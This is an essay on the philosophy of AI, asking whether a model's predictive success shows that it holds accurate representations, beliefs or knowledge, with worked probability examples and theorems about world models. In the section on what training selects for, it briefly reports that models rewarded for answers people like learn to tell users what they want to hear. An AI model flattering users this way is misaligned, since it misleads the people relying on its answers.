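Even if accuracy is the best explanation of success, it doesn't follow that a successful theory is probably accurate. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who concludes from a positive result that they are probably ill commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how rare the disease is.

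Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument makes this mistake. Let A mean that a theory or model is accurate and S that it is successful. Bayes's theorem gives the probability that a successful one is accurate:

P(A|S) = P(S|A) P(A) / [P(S|A) P(A) + P(S|not A) P(not A)]

Realists give reasons to think that P(S|A) is high and P(S|not A) is low. But P(A|S), the probability of accuracy given success, also depends on P(A), the probability of accuracy before anyone knows about the success, and the argument doesn't include a value for P(A).

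Sprenger works out how much this matters if every empirically adequate theory succeeds. A successful theory is then more likely than not to be adequate only if

P(S|not A) < P(A) / P(not A)

where A now stands for empirical adequacy. If a quarter of inadequate theories succeed, P(A) has to be above 20%. For a sceptic who starts at 5%, the argument works only if fewer than about one in 19 inadequate theories succeed. Sceptics have no reason to grant that, since they think false theories succeed quite often. Realists may reply that 5% is too low, but they would need some other argument to establish a higher figure.

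Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann found a way around this in 2018. They considered a whole field of theories and asked how often theories in that field succeed. Scientists can at least estimate this rate, P(S), from the record. Successes come from accurate and inaccurate theories together, so

P(S) = P(S|A) P(A) + P(S|not A) [1 − P(A)]

and rearranging gives

P(A) = [P(S) − P(S|not A)] / [P(S|A) − P(S|not A)]

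Suppose accurate AI models succeed with probability 0.9 and inaccurate ones with probability 0.1, and 30% of all models succeed. Then the probability that a model is accurate, P(A), is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a successful model is accurate is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3, or 0.75. Of 10,000 models, 2,500 would be accurate, and 2,250 of those would succeed, along with 750 of the inaccurate ones.

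If only 12% of models succeed, the same formulas give 0.025 for P(A) and about 0.19 for the probability that a successful model is accurate. The field then has 250 accurate models, of which 225 succeed, but 975 inaccurate models also succeed. When accurate models succeed with probability 0.9 and inaccurate ones with probability 0.1, the overall success rate must exceed 18% for a successful model to be more likely accurate than not.

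So the frequency version needs a trustworthy success rate, which is hard to get for AI models because researchers are more likely to publish a network that works than one that doesn't. Suppose they publish 100 models, of which 30 succeed, and leave another 150 failures unpublished. The published success rate is 30%, but the real rate is 12%. A reader who trusts the published rate would give a successful model a 75% chance of being accurate, when the right figure is about 19%.

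It is also unclear whether to count projects or versions of a model. One project may train hundreds of versions of a network with different settings and keep the best, so counting every version gives a much lower success rate than counting every project. The calculation also treats the model in question as a random draw from its field, but nobody picks AlphaFold 2 at random. A public competition that records every entry would solve part of the problem, though teams would still enter only their better models.

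In *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, Boge (2018) doubts that a field's success rate can tell us how likely a new theory in the field is to be true. Nuclear physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus that contradict one another. Some assume that the particles in a nucleus interact strongly, others that they hardly interact, and physicists need these conflicting assumptions to derive the models' successful predictions. If five successful models contradict each other, at most one is true, so one picked at random has at most a 20% chance of being true, however high the field's success rate. The limit is less strict for accuracy, because models that contradict each other can still be fairly accurate about some of the same things.

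### An argument for AI models

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel used the frequency version in their 2024 argument, but they first had to deal with three differences between a network and a theory. One is that scientists can state a theory in sentences, which are true or false, while a network mostly contains numbers. The three philosophers therefore replaced truth with accuracy. A map, for example, can be accurate about the length of the Nile without being true or false as a sentence is. Accuracy comes in degrees, so a highly accurate model corresponds to an approximately true theory.

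Representation was a harder problem. Ronald Giere had argued that a scientific model can't represent something just by resembling it. Everything resembles everything else in some way, and resemblance runs in both directions, but a sitter does not represent their portrait. Giere concluded that scientists' intentions determine which resemblances matter. Rowbottom and colleagues replied that solving these problems requires only that the model be about its target. They saw no reason why a network couldn't be about something without anyone intending it, as brain states can be according to leading theories of the mind.

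Many philosophers of science would resist this. According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), most accounts of what makes a model represent its target now give the model's users a prominent role. On that view, AlphaFold 2's internal states might represent proteins only because biologists use them to draw conclusions about proteins.

The remaining difference is that nobody can point to a theory inside a network. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that a theory never makes predictions by itself. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Besides Newton's law of gravitation, he used estimates of the planets' masses, a simplified model of the solar system, several approximations and the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the planets' spacing that Neptune turned out not to follow. His success was evidence that this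 combination was accurate overall, not that every part of it was. Rowbottom and colleagues likewise draw a conclusion about the overall accuracy of whatever a network uses to get from its inputs to its outputs.

They argue that a predictive AI model will probably succeed if it accurately represents what its task is about, and will probably fail if it doesn't. Given how often such models succeed, they conclude that a successful one probably has an accurate representation. They give no numbers for AlphaFold 2, but find it natural to think that a network which systematically misrepresented proteins would not predict their shapes so well.

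They claimed that their argument is as good as Putnam's no-miracles argument, so that anyone who accepts his should accept theirs too. They did not claim that their argument is sound, and someone who finds it absurd that AlphaFold 2 represents anything could equally take the comparison as a reason to give up Putnam's argument.

### Quasi-representations and the charge of triviality

In a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom raised two doubts about the claim that the argument for AI was as plausible as the traditional one. *Explaining AI's successes* (Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, 2026) replaced the argument for AI with a weaker one, which concludes only that successful models probably contain quasi-representations. A quasi-representation is something that would count as a representation if it were about anything. For example, a state inside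 a weather network might rise and fall with the strength of a storm and help to produce the forecast, as a representation of the storm would. That state would be a quasi-representation even if philosophers never agreed on whether it was about the storm.

This avoids the disagreement with Giere. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say that even an anti-realist can accept the new argument, because the notion of a quasi-representation can be read as assuming so little. They illustrate the argument with GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather.

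But if the notion of a quasi-representation requires too little, the conclusion may be trivial. The copying network at the harbour has internal states that rise and fall with the water, because it gets them from the gauge. If any state that varies with the target and affects the output is a quasi-representation, then practically every successful predictor has some. The premise that models without them rarely succeed is then true almost by definition, and finding quasi-representations in a network shows little more than that it works.

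Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against this charge and the related complaint that they leave the notion underspecified. Pizzochero and Ratti think quasi-representations are close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns. A pattern is real in Dennett's sense if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. This gives the conclusion some content, because a network that only stored its training cases would not have found such a pattern.

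It would still not distinguish the two harbour networks. "The water does what it did 24 hours and 50 minutes ago" is a short description of a real pattern, and so is an account of the moon's motion. Researchers need probes and interventions to learn which pattern a network has found. Success alone supports the conclusion that the network has captured something about the water, but not that it has captured what moves the water.

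### Memorisation and shortcuts

All versions of the argument as applied to AI share the premise that inaccurate models rarely succeed. Whether this is true depends on how hard it is to succeed. A network that has memorised its training cases can answer all of them correctly while being accurate about nothing else. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel therefore don't count success on the training cases.

Excluding those cases may not be enough, because new cases can be near copies of old ones. Pizzochero and Ratti tested ESM-2, a network that Meta trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They gave it 300 proteins that were added to a public database in 2026, five years after ESM-2's training data ended. For most of them, the network's internal activity was still fairly close to its activity for sequences from the training period. Many newly recorded proteins are relatives of known ones,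 so a late date doesn't guarantee that a protein differs much from those in the training data.

Shortcuts are a greater threat to the premise, since they often work on new cases too. The image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark did well on its test set, even though the watermark is not a feature of horses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", but add that in at least some cases researchers have found genuine algorithms inside networks.

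The no-miracles argument depends heavily on how often shortcuts succeed. In the earlier calculation, 30% of models succeeded, and inaccurate ones succeeded with probability 0.1. If that probability is instead 0.25, the chance that a successful model is accurate drops from 0.75 to about 0.23. Shortcuts may well succeed at least that often on an ordinary test set from the same source as the training data.

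A harder test can restore the argument, as the cancer detector shows. Pizzochero and Ratti measured how often it scored a random cancerous patch higher than a random healthy one, which would happen half the time by chance. It did so 98% of the time on unseen slides from the hospital that supplied the training data, but a network that relied on that hospital's way of staining slides might have done equally well there. At the other hospital, where such a network should have struggled, the figure was 94%. So most of the detector's success did not depend on the first hospital's practices. It could still depend on something else the hospitals have in common, such as the two dyes they both used.

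Suppose a test under changed conditions is so demanding that accurate models pass it with probability 0.8 and inaccurate ones with probability 0.02. If 12% of models pass, the chance that a passing model is accurate is about 0.85. With the easier test, the same success rate gave a chance of only 0.19. The argument can therefore work even when few models succeed, as long as inaccurate models almost never do. But researchers have to design the test with particular shortcuts in mind, and they may not have thought of the one that a network uses.

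### Why prediction works at all

Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where Worley proposed to define truth by prediction, have argued about a more general version of the question. A realist wrote that an external world explains how prediction is possible. A verificationist, someone who thinks a claim has meaning only if experience could bear on it, replied that talk of an external world is incoherent. The verificationist thought prediction works because Occam's razor (the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses) works. The realist answered that the rule is useless unless observations contain patterns that a simple hypothesis can capture, so there must be a reality that supplies them. The verificationist still considered this an added assumption that didn't improve anyone's predictions.

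Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise. A preference for simple hypotheses cannot help when the data has no pattern, so the success of Occam's razor depends on the data as well as the rule. These experiments support the realist on that point, but the verificationist can accept it and still decline to say where the patterns come from.

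The realist also distinguished this argument from the claim that a particular theory's success is evidence of its accuracy. The distinction matters for networks because an external world with regular tides explains why prediction is possible for both of the harbour's good networks, even though one of them has no trace of the moon in it.

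## What more knowledge might require

Philosophers have proposed several conditions that might separate knowledge from lucky true answers and from successful predictions that rely on a shortcut, but they had people and animals in mind. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restated standard definitions of knowledge so that they could apply to language models, and surveyed 100 professional philosophers. It also found inconsistencies and gaps in how language-model researchers use the word "knowledge".

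### Reliable processes

According to Alvin Goldman's version of reliabilism, a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman explain in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* that reliability here is the proportion of the beliefs a process produces that are true. The believer doesn't have to give reasons, so a network could meet this condition if its outputs count as beliefs.

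The difficulty is deciding which process to assess. Suppose a language model correctly answers 99 out of 100 questions about capitals, but gives a real and relevant citation for only 40 out of 100 requests for scholarly citations. It then answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If the process behind this answer is "answering questions about capitals", it is 99% reliable. If the process is "answering requests for facts", it is about 70% reliable, with 139 out of 200 correct. The lower figure also depends on what people ask. With 900 questions about capitals and 100 requests for citations, the same model would be about 93% reliable.

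Someone could also describe the process very narrowly, as "answering this question in these words". If the model always gives the same answer, that process is 100% reliable whenever the answer is true. Every true answer would then be justified, and the condition would no longer rule out lucky answers. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to choose the right description.

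Looking inside a network can help researchers decide which outputs to score separately. If different components produce the capitals and the citations, that is a good reason to score them separately. But components can overlap, and researchers can group them coarsely or finely, so they still have to choose how to divide the outputs.

Reliability may also add less to predictive success than it seems to, because a network's score on held-out cases is already an estimate of Goldman's ratio. Both of the harbour's good networks are reliable on ordinary days, including the one that copies old gauge readings.

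Paul Churchland wanted a version of reliabilism that required more of a network's internals. He replaced truth with "representational success", which a network has when distances between its patterns of internal activity match similarities between things in the world. He compared networks to maps in this sense. Guarini and colleagues tested this idea on small networks that sorted photographs of faces into male and female. One network learned from 44 pictures and sorted the other 45, and a second learned from those 45 and sorted the 44. Each got about 89% of the new faces right, but their internal activity grouped the faces differently. Networks that learned all 89 pictures perfectly could also end up with different groupings.

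We would call two such networks equally reliable before learning anything about their groupings. Guarini and colleagues concluded that Churchland had confused reliability with the explanation for it. They added that there are many ways to measure the distance between two patterns of activity, none obviously right for faces. Their objection works against Churchland's definition but leaves open whether knowledge requires the explanation as well as reliability.

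Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, defended a reliabilist view on which a network's outputs are warranted only within a human practice that has robust indicators of the network's reliability and a basis in science, and competence belongs mainly to that practice. This is a good account of when a harbour master should trust a forecast. But Goldman's condition is that the process be reliable, and a process can be reliable before anyone checks it. If an engineer copies a well-tested network onto a computer that nobody monitors, the copy is as reliable as the original.

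### What a state was selected to indicate

Reliabilists assume that a belief is about something. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain how an internal state could be about anything.

Dretske started from the idea that a state carries information about a condition if it depends on that condition, as the number of rings in a tree trunk depends on the tree's age. But this definition doesn't allow for mistakes. If a state in an image network responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, it carries information about "dog or fox at dusk", so its response to a fox at dusk doesn't count as a mistake.

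Functional theories solve this problem by appealing to a state's history. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) summarises them as holding that the role a state was selected, learned or trained to perform determines when it is correct and when it is in error. If training strengthened the state because it helped to pick out dogs, its function is to indicate dogs, and responding to a fox is a mistake. A thing can have a function it rarely performs, as in Millikan's example of sperm cells, most of which never fertilise an egg.

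Unlike natural selection, which acts on many organisms, training adjusts a single network. But Dretske allowed that learning can also give a state its function, if the state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Error-driven training fits this description well. If a state that tracks the moon's position would improve the tide forecast, training strengthens that state's influence on the output. The description doesn't fit every state in a network, because some may be by-products that never affected the error. A probe might read the moon's position from such a state, but the state would not have the function of indicating it.

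It is less clear whether training a language model selects for truth or only for likely text. In the first stage of training, the error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in the training text, 70% of the sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney", and that nothing earlier in the text helps to predict which. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error of

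−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

A model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has an average error of

−(0.7 ln 0.99 + 0.3 ln 0.01) ≈ 1.39

So training would push the second model away from the truth and toward the mixture of answers that people write.

Real text usually contains helpful clues, such as signs that it comes from an encyclopedia or from a schoolchild's quiz answers. A model could predict both kinds of text better if it separately tracked which city is the capital and how careful the writer is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that it is a mistake to infer how a system works from the goal of its training. A language model might track the truth as a means of predicting text.

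Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, add that the training text is full of knowledge. They reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to predict what they will say to each other. Bender and Koller held that the octopus could never grasp what the words mean, since it has never been to the surface. Gomes and Shyam answer that people have no direct access to most of what they know either. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who argues that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge just as well as direct experience can.

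This is a good reply to the claim that a text-only system could never know anything about the world. But it doesn't show that a given model has learned the knowledge in its training text without the errors, because text that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital reaches the model in the same way as text that correctly names Canberra.

On functional theories, it is also hard to specify exactly what a state was selected to indicate. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies but also at small dark pellets. Its detector's function might be to indicate flies or to indicate small dark moving things. The two nearly always went together in the ponds where frogs evolved, so detecting either would have served the frog equally well. In a language model's training text, what is true and what careful writers assert also nearly always go together, so we can't tell from the history of selection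 which of them an internal state is supposed to indicate.

Later training might favour truth or pleasing people, depending on what developers reward. When they reward correct answers to mathematics problems, they select for correctness fairly directly. Herrmann and Levinstein note that when developers reward the answers people like, models get better at telling users what they want to hear. The same model could therefore have some states that training selected for truth in mathematics and others that it selected for pleasing people in other subjects.

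### One cause behind many answers

On Martin Davies's account, whether a system has tacit knowledge depends on how it produces its answers now, whatever its history. Suppose two systems can each answer the same twenty differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. One is a lookup table with a separate row for each question. The other has a single internal state for the tower's location, and all twenty answers depend on it. The two systems give identical answers, but only the second meets Davies's main condition, causal systematicity, which requires answers that share a meaning to share a cause.

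An intervention can distinguish the table from the internal state. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" in one row of the table changes one answer, while changing the internal state changes all twenty. A new wording would also distinguish them, since the table has no row for it, but the table's owner could add more rows.

Davies set two other conditions. A system's inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for a system that handles sentences. Inputs with the same meaning must also share some property that sends them to the same mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks typically fail the second condition, because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee", and the two patterns need not share any element.

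Budding relaxes the condition by arguing that similarity can substitute for a shared property. Language models represent words as points in a space with very many dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Budding argues that this closeness leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways. This might not always happen, since a network can treat two nearby points quite differently. The experiments in which Meng and colleagues edited facts in a language model, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, are better evidence for a common cause.

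Meng and colleagues first disrupted a model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer. They then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back, and rewrote the association there. Most of their edits also worked for other wordings and left unrelated facts alone, as we would expect if one state underlies a whole family of answers. But when Hase and colleagues repeated the work, they found that edits in other places were about as effective. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found where the model stores a fact. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

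Some philosophers object to calling any of this knowledge. They say that a person who knows that Paris is the capital of France must have some concept of a capital, and can use the belief for many purposes. A state of tacit knowledge, by contrast, might be used in only one narrow task.

A more basic problem is that causal systematicity doesn't require truth. After the edit that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, its answers about the tower could still have a common cause, but they were now wrong. Requiring the answers to be true as well would still allow for luck. Suppose researchers picked a city at random, edited the model to place the tower there, and happened to pick Paris. The model's answers would be true and have a common cause, but we would not say it knew where the tower was. To rule this out, we also need an account of how the model's internal state came to match the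 world, such as reliabilism or a functional theory.

### Knowledge as an ability

Yildirim and Paul contrast instrumental knowledge, which consists of abilities, with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. According to Goddu and colleagues, Yildirim and Paul propose that a model's appropriate outputs are evidence that it has inferred a task's structure, which may reflect causes in the real world.

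Knowledge is traditionally said to require truth, belief and justification. Suppose a traveller asks a language model where the Japanese garden Koraku-en is, and it answers that the garden is in Okayama, across the river from the castle. The answer is true, so it meets the first condition. If knowledge is an ability, belief could be a stable tendency to give this answer however the traveller words the question, and to use it when planning a day out. Justification could be the model's record of getting such questions right.

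Understood this way, instrumental knowledge adds little to predictive success beyond a requirement of truth. That requirement matters for a language model, because the most likely continuation of a text can be false, but it makes no difference for the harbour's tide networks, which were trained to predict the actual height of the water. An outsider can observe both stable answers and a good record in the outputs, and a large enough lookup table could have them too.

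Goddu and colleagues object that the proposal treats language models as agents when they are models, more like the traveller's map than the traveller.

Worldly knowledge would involve a world model. A system with a model of the garden's surroundings would have internal states for the garden, the river and the castle, arranged like the real places. It could work out that someone walking from the castle to the garden has to cross the river, and find another route if the nearest bridge closed. If language models had no world models, instrumental knowledge might be the most they could have.

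That premise is too sweeping. Herrmann and Levinstein cite strong evidence that language models represent directions in space and relations between colours. Freeborn also credits networks trained on the board game Othello and on modular arithmetic with internal models of those domains. These networks show that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can acquire a world model, though they are too small and specialised to show that a chatbot has a model of Okayama. A single language model could have worldly knowledge of some subjects and only instrumental knowledge of others.

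### Four standards for belief

Counting a stable tendency to answer as a belief is a lenient standard. Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter one, which requires looking inside the model. Economists and decision theorists often infer what people believe from their bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows probably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect winnings, and it isn't clear that it would care about them, but researchers can read and change every number inside it.

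They therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it some degree of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes. They give four standards for judging whether researchers have found one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** The marks should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to have learned the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only for reasonable beliefs. They decided against it because reasonableness is hard to test and does less to explain why a model succeeds.
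- **Coherence:** A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its denial as false. The marks should also survive rewording and work for combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** The same kind of mark, read in the same way, should work for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and every other subject.
- **Use:** The mark should influence what the model writes. An accurate mark that has no effect on the output does not guide the model as a belief would.

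Accuracy is too weak by itself, because researchers can only test it on settled questions, where "true" coincides with other properties, such as "accepted by scientists". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even or an odd number of stars, but it has to be one or the other. However, coherence isn't enough either, because the sentences that are true in a consistent work of fiction are also coherent.

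Accuracy and coherence together rule out more than either does alone. A mark that follows a fictional world in which Paris is in Germany fails on accuracy. A yes-or-no mark for what scientists accept fails on coherence, because they accept neither "the number of stars is even" nor "the number of stars is odd", though one of these must be true. A mark could still follow a coherent story that matches the real world on every question researchers can check. So far, researchers' probes for marks of truth have failed much easier tests, such as adding the word "not" to a sentence.

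Uniformity is the most questionable of the four. A model could have one mark for truths about numbers and a different one for truths about cities, and each could be accurate and guide what the model writes. The model would fail this standard, but it wouldn't obviously know any less about numbers or cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say they want standards that are useful to people studying a model. A single mark is easier to find and to use as a lie detector, but that is no reason to think belief requires one.

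The four standards also concern belief, not knowledge. A model could meet all of them and still be right about a particular fact by luck, so knowledge would require a further condition on justification.

### Understanding in patches

Freeborn combines several of these ideas in an account of "systematic understanding". On this account, a system understands a property of a target, such as the height of the tide, if it meets four conditions. First, it contains an adequate model of part of the target. Second, the model tracks the property without memorising it. Third, stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target. The rules that turn a gauge reading into the network's input are one example. Fourth, the system itself can use the model to derive approximately correct answers.

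To separate learning from memorising, Freeborn uses a precise version of Dennett's test for a real pattern, which is whether it shortens the description of the data. A hypothesis H achieves real compression of the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data outright, L(H) the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in what the hypothesis leaves out.

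For example, a year of hourly tide heights has 8,760 entries. At 10 bits each, listing them takes 87,600 bits. Suppose a formula based on the motions of the moon and sun takes 2,000 bits to state, and correcting its errors takes another 3 bits per hour. The total is 2,000 + 26,280 = 28,280 bits, about a third of the original. A second year of data would double the list but leave the formula unchanged.

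Shortcuts, such as copying old gauge readings, compress data too. Freeborn therefore adds the requirement that a system's answers stay approximately right when we change things that shouldn't matter to the property. For instance, a tide forecast should still be approximately right after the gauge is replaced with a different brand.

Whether a network passes then depends largely on who decides which changes shouldn't matter. The copying network fails if a broken gauge is one of those changes, but it may pass if the gauge's readings are part of the normal setup. Freeborn accepts that the choice depends on our interests. The same network can therefore understand the tides for one purpose and not for another. Reliabilists face a similar problem in choosing a process.

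Freeborn's simplest experiment shows another difficulty. A small network learned a quantity that varies from point to point in space and equals zero exactly on the surface of a ring doughnut. It trained on 262,144 points, and its training included no explicit information about holes. Software then drew the surface where the network's output was zero, and that surface had exactly one hole. Freeborn concludes that the network has a structural understanding of this feature.

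But a network that approximates the quantity closely enough will normally produce a surface with one hole, so the result may show little beyond the accuracy of its predictions. It is also unclear whether the network itself derives the hole. Freeborn counts the drawing software as part of the system but also describes it as a tool of the human investigator.

In another experiment, Freeborn trained two systems on some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted a curve directly from dates to positions in the sky. The other had to calculate the positions from an elliptical orbit, and its estimate of the eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the ellipse is) was about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Both reproduced the observations fairly well, but only the second represented an orbit. Freeborn had built in the ellipse, so the idea that the orbit is elliptical came mostly from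 Kepler and the programmer.

Freeborn expects most networks to have real but "fractured" understanding. They capture many local regularities without uniting them under a few general principles, and their internal variables rarely match the natural ones, such as an orbit's eccentricity. As an example, Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the language models they studied did arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works for some numbers, rather than memorised sums or a general rule.

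Freeborn's explanation is that a large network can fit its data with many different patchworks. Training makes small local improvements, so it tends to find one of them first. Once the error is low, there is little pressure to reorganise the patches into something simpler, unless engineers add some, for example by penalising large weights.

This would explain why a model can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. It also makes knowledge a matter of degree. If the patches keep shrinking, the network eventually becomes a lookup table, and Freeborn doesn't say how small they can get before understanding disappears. People have similar limits, since someone who can catch a ball on Earth would probably miss it on the moon. Freeborn leaves language and causal understanding for later work, and so doesn't answer Goddu and colleagues' objection that predicting a pattern doesn't require understanding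 its causes.

### Which accounts require looking inside

| Account | Can outsiders test it from answers alone? | What looking inside adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | Yes, once they have chosen a process | A reason to treat two processes as separate |
| Information and function | No | What a state responds to; the training history is also needed |
| Tacit knowledge | No, because a lookup table can give the same answers | Whether one state causes a whole family of answers |
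| Instrumental knowledge | Yes | Whether the system also has a world model |
| Four standards for belief | No | Whether there is a mark of truth that meets the standards |
| Systematic understanding | Partly, by changing the conditions | Whether there is a compact model, and how fractured it is |

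## Mathematical results on whether success requires an accurate internal model

A lookup table can give the same answers as a system with a world model, so correct answers to a limited set of questions never prove that a world model exists. But some kinds of success might be so broad that no system could achieve them without accurate information about its world. Several theorems make this idea precise. The no-miracles argument has to assume that inaccurate models rarely succeed, and these theorems replace that assumption with a proof from stated conditions.

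### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome that the two produce together. A good regulator makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable it is, as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this follows a rule

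R = h(S)

so it always responds to the same state in the same way. The idea of the proof is that if a regulator gave two responses to one state, and these led to different outcomes, it could make Z more predictable by always producing whichever outcome was already more common. If both responses led to the same outcome, it would need only one of them.

Conant and Ashby called h a model of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that h can assign the same response to every state. For example, a dock gate that stays shut keeps the water level in the dock constant but contains no information about the tide outside. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

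### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a stronger result about agents that keep succeeding when their world changes. They describe the world with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and with the probability of each effect given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, which earns a score called its utility, U. An agent's policy π is its rule for choosing, and its regret is the average utility it loses by not following the best policy π*. The theorem assumes that

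E[U | π*] − E[U | π] ≤ δ

after every "local" intervention on the world. A local intervention might fix a variable at one value, or shift all its values by the same amount. The bound must also hold for random mixtures of interventions. The agent knows which intervention has happened but gets no practice under the new conditions.

Such an agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the weakest arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well under these interventions.

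The proof works by finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose a program inspects parts from a factory and scores a point for rejecting a faulty part or passing a sound one. It can't see the faults, and an unknown share p of the parts is faulty. If someone replaces a random fraction q of the parts with faulty ones, the faulty share becomes q + (1 − q)p, and the best decision flips from "pass" to "reject" when this share reaches one half. If the program's decision flips at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. If fixing the factory's oven at a high temperature changes the q at which the decision flips, the temperature must affect how many parts are faulty.

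The theorem has a few exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. It also covers only decisions that don't alter the variables they are scored on, so it applies to forecasting the tide but not to steering a ship. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

The theorem's main limitation is that it applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those they never observe. The harbour network that copies old readings fails under one such intervention, a broken gauge, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, however well it forecasts on ordinary days. Passing a single test under changed conditions wouldn't make the theorem apply either.

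### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues later kept the world fixed and varied the agent's goals instead. They assumed a world with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state completely, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. They write P_ss′(a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities.

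A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps. The agent must satisfy a regret bound for every goal up to a certain depth:

P(success | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success | π*)

If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy.

A robot pushing a stiff door illustrates how a world model can be recovered. The door opens on 30% of pushes. The robot meets its goal if it raises its left arm and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it raises its right arm and the door then opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best policy is to raise the arm that matches the more likely result.

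| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right arm |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left arm |

The robot switches arms at k = 3, and dividing 3 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. An outsider can find this number without looking inside the robot or watching it push the door. Ten pushes give only a rough estimate, because an optimal robot would also switch at 3 if the true probability were anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.36. With more pushes the range narrows. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, and the regret bound limits how far off it can be. Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is at most

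√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability. A goal with N pushes has a depth of 2N + 1. For the door, a hundred pushes and a δ of 0.1 put the estimate within about 0.05 of the truth. Even if the robot achieved only a tenth of the best success rate, 10,000 pushes would put it within about 0.015. For rare events the guarantee is weaker in relative terms. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the possible error after a hundred pushes would be about three times the true probability, so a fairly competent agent may have learned nothing about such events.

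The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. These agents need to know which action is best, but their choice of an action doesn't reveal how likely it is to work. If every action leads to the same results with the same probabilities, then every choice is optimal, whatever those probabilities are. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can never rule out such a world, and so can't set limits on any of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that no method of analysing the choices can set such limits.

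Richens and colleagues also tested the recovery procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But for the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. They had designed these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but not that an agent without such a design would acquire one.

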